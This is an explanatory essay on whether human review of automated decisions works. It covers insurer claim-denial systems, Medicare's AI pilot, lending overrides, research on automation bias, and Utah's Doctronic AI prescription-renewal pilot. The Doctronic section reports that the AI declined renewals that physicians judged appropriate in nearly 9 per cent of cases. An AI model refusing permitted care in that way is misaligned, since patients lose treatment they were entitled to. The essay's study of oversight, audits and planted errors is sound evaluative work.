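The finance ministry reportedly paid €30,000 or more in compensation to at least 20,000 parents who weren't really victims, despite warnings from officials (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026, citing a Dutch newspaper's investigation). If so, the mistakes cost at least €600 million. They are far less cruel than the original ones, but both times the state acted on thousands of cases without properly establishing the facts of each.

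### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular conditions. If a claim doesn't match, the computer marks it for denial and a company doctor signs the denial.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without seeing patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one of them said. A doctor who works like this can catch only the errors visible in the list of claims itself.

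The reason was largely cost. Processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A genuine review of each denial would probably have cost more than that.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor, and the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been difficult to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second review failed even though it considered his case individually, so lack of time wasn't the only problem.

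Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. Patients can still be billed for that treatment if the claim is denied. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told PBS that the system does approve some claims automatically, but that the 300,000 were all denials.

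Cigna could defend the list more easily than the signatures. If the list is medically sound, comparing two codes is clerical work and a doctor adds little. But then the company should describe the denial as automatic and make it easy to get a real review, because a letter signed by a doctor suggests to the patient that a doctor has already considered the case.

Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. In the California case, the judge accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Both sides proposed a timetable that gave the remaining plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask for a class action, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

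### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is harder to judge because the company says the software makes no decisions. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

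The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth Group replies in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only its physicians can deny coverage, and that they assess each patient without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians.

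Even if all this is true, the software could still influence who loses care. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay, but says they also use their own clinical judgement. A patient who is reviewed earlier can be referred to a physician and refused care earlier. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, adds that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the industry and takes this from earlier reporting on internal documents. If this is right, coordinators had the authority to approve more care but were under strong pressure not to.

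A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the increase alone doesn't show what effect the software had.

The court has dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on the software's design, the incentives for coordinators and the work of its internal AI review board, but allowed it to withhold the source code (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class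 action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Potter explains that the 90 per cent error rate that many reports give for nH Predict is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, according to the lawsuit, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has rechecked the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could in principle be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

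People who appeal aren't a random sample. They tend to have stronger cases, more at stake, or a relative with time to help. They may also send in documents the insurer didn't have, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. But someone who is ill and alone may have an excellent case and never appeal.

Michigan offers a rough test of how well appeals measure the error rate, because the state also rechecked fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 70 per cent of them. Among the cases that people did appeal, the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings stood, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An error rate of 92 per cent, based on appeals alone, was therefore too high, but most people who didn't appeal had been wronged too.

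Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, together denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials and won at least partly in 80.7 per cent of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 9 per cent of all denials at least in part, but the figures don't show how many of the rest were wrong. They also cover decisions made both with and without AI. To find the real error rate, a regulator would have to send a random sample of all denials, including unchallenged ones, to independent doctors.

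### Laws that require a clinician

Many American states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. After ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying.

California has since passed a more specific law, in force since January 2025. Only a licensed clinician competent in the medical issue may deny care as unnecessary, and an AI tool must use the patient's own history rather than rely solely on group data. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a physician or other suitable professional to review such denials.

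These laws help against an insurer that involves no clinician. But Cigna's denials carried a doctor's signature, and UnitedHealth says its physicians make every denial. A rule about who decides also needs to require evidence of how they decide, such as whether they opened the record and how long they spent on it. A doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that they read it, since they could leave the file open while doing something else.

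### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, requires advance approval for few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR, which tests AI-assisted approval for some additional services in six states. A different technology company handles the requests in each state. Licensed clinicians must finalise any denial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*, but neither the agency that runs Medicare nor the vendor for Oklahoma would explain how that vendor's algorithm works.

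Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians make a real difference. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that initial approvals covered about 62 per cent of requests, rising to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that hadn't passed the first stage (22 of every 38), in sharp contrast to Cigna's batches. The figures also mean that the first stage delayed a lot of acceptable care. Nobody has published an independent check of the 16 per cent of requests that the physicians still refused.

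Hospitals say that patients now wait longer, according to BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that after a refusal, the provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim for it. A clinic that can't risk an unpaid bill may not treat the patient, which leaves no claim to appeal.

This weakens the pilot's main financial safeguard. The vendors earn money from refusals, but Medicare takes a payment back if the provider wins an appeal, according to the National Law Review. The penalty works only if providers appeal. To address this, Medicare could audit a random sample of refusals and take back the payment for each wrong one.

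### When a loan officer overrules the score

Lenders have used credit scores for decades. Software commonly approves applicants above one cut-off and refuses those below another, while a loan officer decides the cases in between. Some lenders now use machine-learning models that draw on more data than a traditional score. The officer may be able to override the result, but the lenders in the SCHUFA case rarely lent to applicants with poor scores.

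American law gives rejected credit applicants some means of checking the decision themselves. A lender must generally send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

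Telling applicants why they were refused can be more effective than a second look by a busy officer, because applicants know their own affairs. Someone who reads "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can point out that the lender missed a second job. The Dutch parents could not correct errors this way because the tax authority refused to tell them what was wrong with their applications. However, the reasons a lender gives may be inaccurate. A complex model may combine hundreds of factors, so the lender has to estimate which ones mattered most, and different methods of estimating can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

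It is much harder to establish whether loan officers improve decisions by overruling a score. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who saw a score predicted defaults less accurately than the score alone, but they weren't loan officers. An officer may know something the score doesn't reflect, such as that the applicant's employer has just announced closures.

A lender sees repayments only on the loans it makes, so it can't fully check its officers' decisions to overrule a credit score. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants despite scores that put their risk of default at 15 per cent. If only 16 of them (8 per cent) default, the officers probably knew something useful. But when officers refuse people whom the score would have accepted, nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid. A lender could find out by approving a small random share of them. It would lose money on some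 of these loans, but it would learn how many good borrowers its officers turn away.

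## What makes human review work better, and when is another safeguard needed?

A lender can measure its officers' judgement by approving a few applicants at random, but this doesn't improve it. Researchers have tested several ways to improve reviewers directly. Most help somewhat, but most also take extra time or lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer. An AI system suggested answers, some of them wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to choose an answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped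 most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that lets staff choose the software they like best might therefore end up with the version that does least to make them check the AI's suggestions.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore raises both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. When the AI is rarely wrong, this does more harm than good unless the organisation treats disagreement as a reason to get more evidence.

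### Explanations and confidence scores

Showing reviewers an explanation of the AI's answer is the most popular way to improve human review, but one of the least reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on law-school admission questions and on judging whether reviews were positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

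Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) also found that explanations did little to protect professionals from biased AI advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

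| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard AI with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance.

Explanations do help when they make an error easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with AI help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route quick to check, people followed wrong answers less often. The equivalent for a lawyer would be a link to the exact passage of a judgment meant to support a claim. But a clinician can't tell from a heat map's coloured patch on an X-ray whether the diagnosis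 is right.

Showing people a model's confidence doesn't always make their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold, and showed some of them the model's confidence in each prediction. Those people followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate, apparently because they had too little relevant knowledge that the model lacked. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT did improve doctors' scores, perhaps because doctors who received a warning had the knowledge to act on it.

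### Caseloads and planted errors

American laboratories that screen cervical smears offer a precedent for limiting caseloads. Under federal rules that followed a 1988 law, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. A supervisor sets each screener's limit based on their performance. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners called negative. There seems to be no comparable limit for people who check AI outputs, such as the nurse with 200 triage recommendations.

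A caseload limit gives reviewers more time but doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group tried several ways to make people less ready to answer "nothing there", and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare.

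Planted errors give reviewers this kind of practice and also measure the detection rate. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into screeners' X-rays. A hospital could put known mistakes into a small share of AI summaries and, before the summaries reached patients' records, remove any mistakes the reviewer missed. Measuring the detection rate precisely would take many planted errors. If a nurse catches 12 of 20, the nurse's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. If the nurse catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. Because so many are needed, most organisations would have to measure teams instead of individuals. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who get good at spotting absurd doses may still miss an omitted allergy.

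Faas and colleagues think the job itself needs redesigning. After running the workshops in which people checked AI marking, the researchers drew up twelve design considerations, based on a theory that good work is stimulating, builds mastery, gives people agency, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. This is sensible advice for keeping people in the job, but nobody has yet shown that software designed this way helps them catch more errors.

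### A second reader, or fewer cases

If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 16 per cent of errors get past both. But if they see the same persuasive AI answer and miss the same errors, 40 per cent still get through, and the organisation has paid for a second review that caught nothing more. A second reviewer is therefore most valuable when working from the original evidence, without having seen the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's. Letting either reviewer reject an output also raises the false rejection rate, from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent if their false rejections are independent.

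Routing saves effort by sending people only the cases where they are likely to help. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis*, trained a system to decide when to rely on AI and when to defer to clinicians. In a simulation on past British mammograms, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than two readers with an arbitrator, with no more missed cancers and 66 per cent less work for clinicians. MASAI later showed that a related approach works in live screening.

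Routing uncertain cases to a person misses mistakes that the model makes without any sign of uncertainty, so an organisation also needs to check a random sample of the cases it doesn't route.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks governments have trusted human reviewers too much. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person can override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence contradicts this.

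He also argues that the policies can do harm. An agency that wants a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision, which makes the algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The Dutch benefits scandal fits this account well, since officials formally reviewed the high-risk files but didn't know why the model had chosen them.

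Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, including that its officials would catch errors. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

Defenders of human review can reply that an imperfect check is still worth having. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could get information from the caller that the software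 didn't have. Without their review, more of the wrong scores would have affected decisions.

A named reviewer also gives the person affected someone to question and, in some cases, sue. This is valuable only if the reviewer had a real chance to prevent the error. Otherwise the reviewer becomes the crumple zone that Elish described, taking the blame in place of the organisation.

The reply is a strong argument against dropping human review, but Green's proposal lets agencies keep it. The hotline could have passed his test by showing how often staff resisted wrong scores. His approach has practical limits, though, because private lenders and insurers have no legislature to approve their software, and a public vote can't establish whether an algorithm is accurate. Agencies should have to meet the same standard when they keep an old process, because officials working without an algorithm make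 mistakes too.

### When the override is the mistake

Reviewers who can overrule a system can replace its good decisions with worse ones. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could overrule the test, and those who appeared to do so more often made worse hires, measured by how long the workers stayed. On average, the managers' exceptions did more harm than good, though some managers may have known something useful about an applicant. In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that when an AI is better than the person working with it, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone.

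In such cases the best policy may be to let the system act alone, but only on the task and the kinds of people it was tested on. The clearest precedent is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 primary care patients and analysed results from 819. Judged against an independent reading centre, the system achieved 87.2 per cent sensitivity and 90.7 per cent specificity, above the preset thresholds of 85 and 82.5 per cent.

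IDx-DR still missed about one in eight people with the disease. Its use is defensible because many patients with diabetes don't get an eye examination at all, and because a positive result sends the patient to a specialist. It also does only one thing, while a language model that holds a conversation can go wrong in many more ways. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model as of April 2026.

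### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether a language-model system performs well enough to be given the same independence. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines through Doctronic, an AI health service. The state allows this under a 12-month agreement that suspends some of its licensing rules.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a prescription database, then the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the software finds no problem, it can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient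 to a clinician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

In Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, physicians are supposed to withdraw in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they review each of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before it goes to the pharmacy, and each of the next 1,000 after it has gone there. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company checks 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, physicians would review only 100 of the next 1,000 renewals. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", but seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal.

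Doctronic's physicians produced the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

The way the 97 per cent figure was measured favours the AI. A second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. The physicians also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice. Physicians who see a recommendation to renew before they decide may also be too ready to agree with it.

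The AI was also cautious. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of its decisions not to renew and thought the other 31 per cent, nearly 9 per cent of all cases, were too careful. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who had been refused unnecessarily, but the agreement rates from the more cautious version would no longer describe the one in use.

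According to later data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the physicians reviewed all the renewals that the AI completed, that is a little over 2 per cent. Doctronic reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no serious incidents but no robust evidence of benefit yet.

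Even if reviewers found no dangerous errors in the first phase, there would still be considerable doubt about the true error rate. In that case, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of cases, which for 250 renewals is 1.2 per cent, or one in 83. If physicians catch only half of the dangerous renewals, the true rate could be about 2.4 per cent. If reviewers checked another 1,000 cases and again found no dangerous errors, the 1.2 per cent figure would fall to 0.24 per cent.

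Doctors' organisations have mostly opposed the pilot. In April, Utah's medical licensing board demanded its immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the programme only after launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the plan beforehand. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe without a physician, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, said that in his own practice he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

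Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require regular blood tests. The software asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* note that the public documents don't show that it has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A patient who wrongly remembers a normal result may never reach a clinician, which is another example of the confident mistake.

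The agreement also weakens the argument that human involvement keeps somebody accountable. Utah has promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, but it means the prescription names someone who didn't judge it. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. However, Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the same researchers.

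Supporters can fairly point out that most Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors, and that without the service, someone who can't get an appointment may stop taking a blood pressure drug. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. The pilot can't yet show whether people are better off, because it has measured agreement with physicians, not whether patients take their medicine or stay well.

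Utah has responded to some of the criticism. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, it has started an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and tightened its medical-record requirements. In October it announced further pilots with outside evaluators, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Bressman would go further and license clinical AI against national standards, because companies now "define their own benchmarks" and study performance after they deploy.

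### Safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight means checking single outputs, systemic oversight means monitoring across many cases, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. Systemic and compliance oversight can still protect patients when a nurse who checks summaries is tired or too trusting.

Testing before use is part of the systemic layer. An organisation can run the AI on real cases without acting on its answers, then compare those answers with decisions by people who haven't seen them. Utah could do this during the first phase by hiding the AI's recommendation from physicians in a random half of cases. If physicians approved noticeably fewer renewals in that half, part of the 91 per cent agreement would be due to automation bias.

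After launch, somebody has to audit what happens to people as well as what reviewers decide. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital three weeks after a bad renewal might not tell the company, or might not connect the two events. Calling a random sample of patients a month later would find more of these cases. An expert should also review a random sample of overrides, comparing the reviewer's decision with the AI's without knowing which is which. If the AI's decisions are better, managers should restrict overrides or require a reason for each one.

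Appeals catch wrongful refusals better than wrongful approvals. A patient whose renewal is refused knows at once and can complain, but a patient who gets a renewal they shouldn't have had probably won't, and neither will a borrower who receives a loan they can't afford. Utah makes Doctronic tell every user how to complain to the state, which is useful, but it has also exempted the AI service from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. A patient who suspects a mistake may therefore lack the evidence to prove it. Appeals can replace prior review only when the person affected can recognise the error and has the documents to show it, and the harm can still be put right.

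When none of these safeguards is good enough, the remaining option is not to deploy the system. Microsoft chose this for face recognition at traffic stops. An organisation should also refuse to deploy a system when a missed error would be grave and the organisation can't find out whether its reviewers catch errors. Stopping is harder after launch, because by then patients depend on the service and the company has plans to expand. Oskowitz already hopes to have the AI order tests and analyse the results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. Officials are more likely to use this power if they decide in advance which results would justify it.
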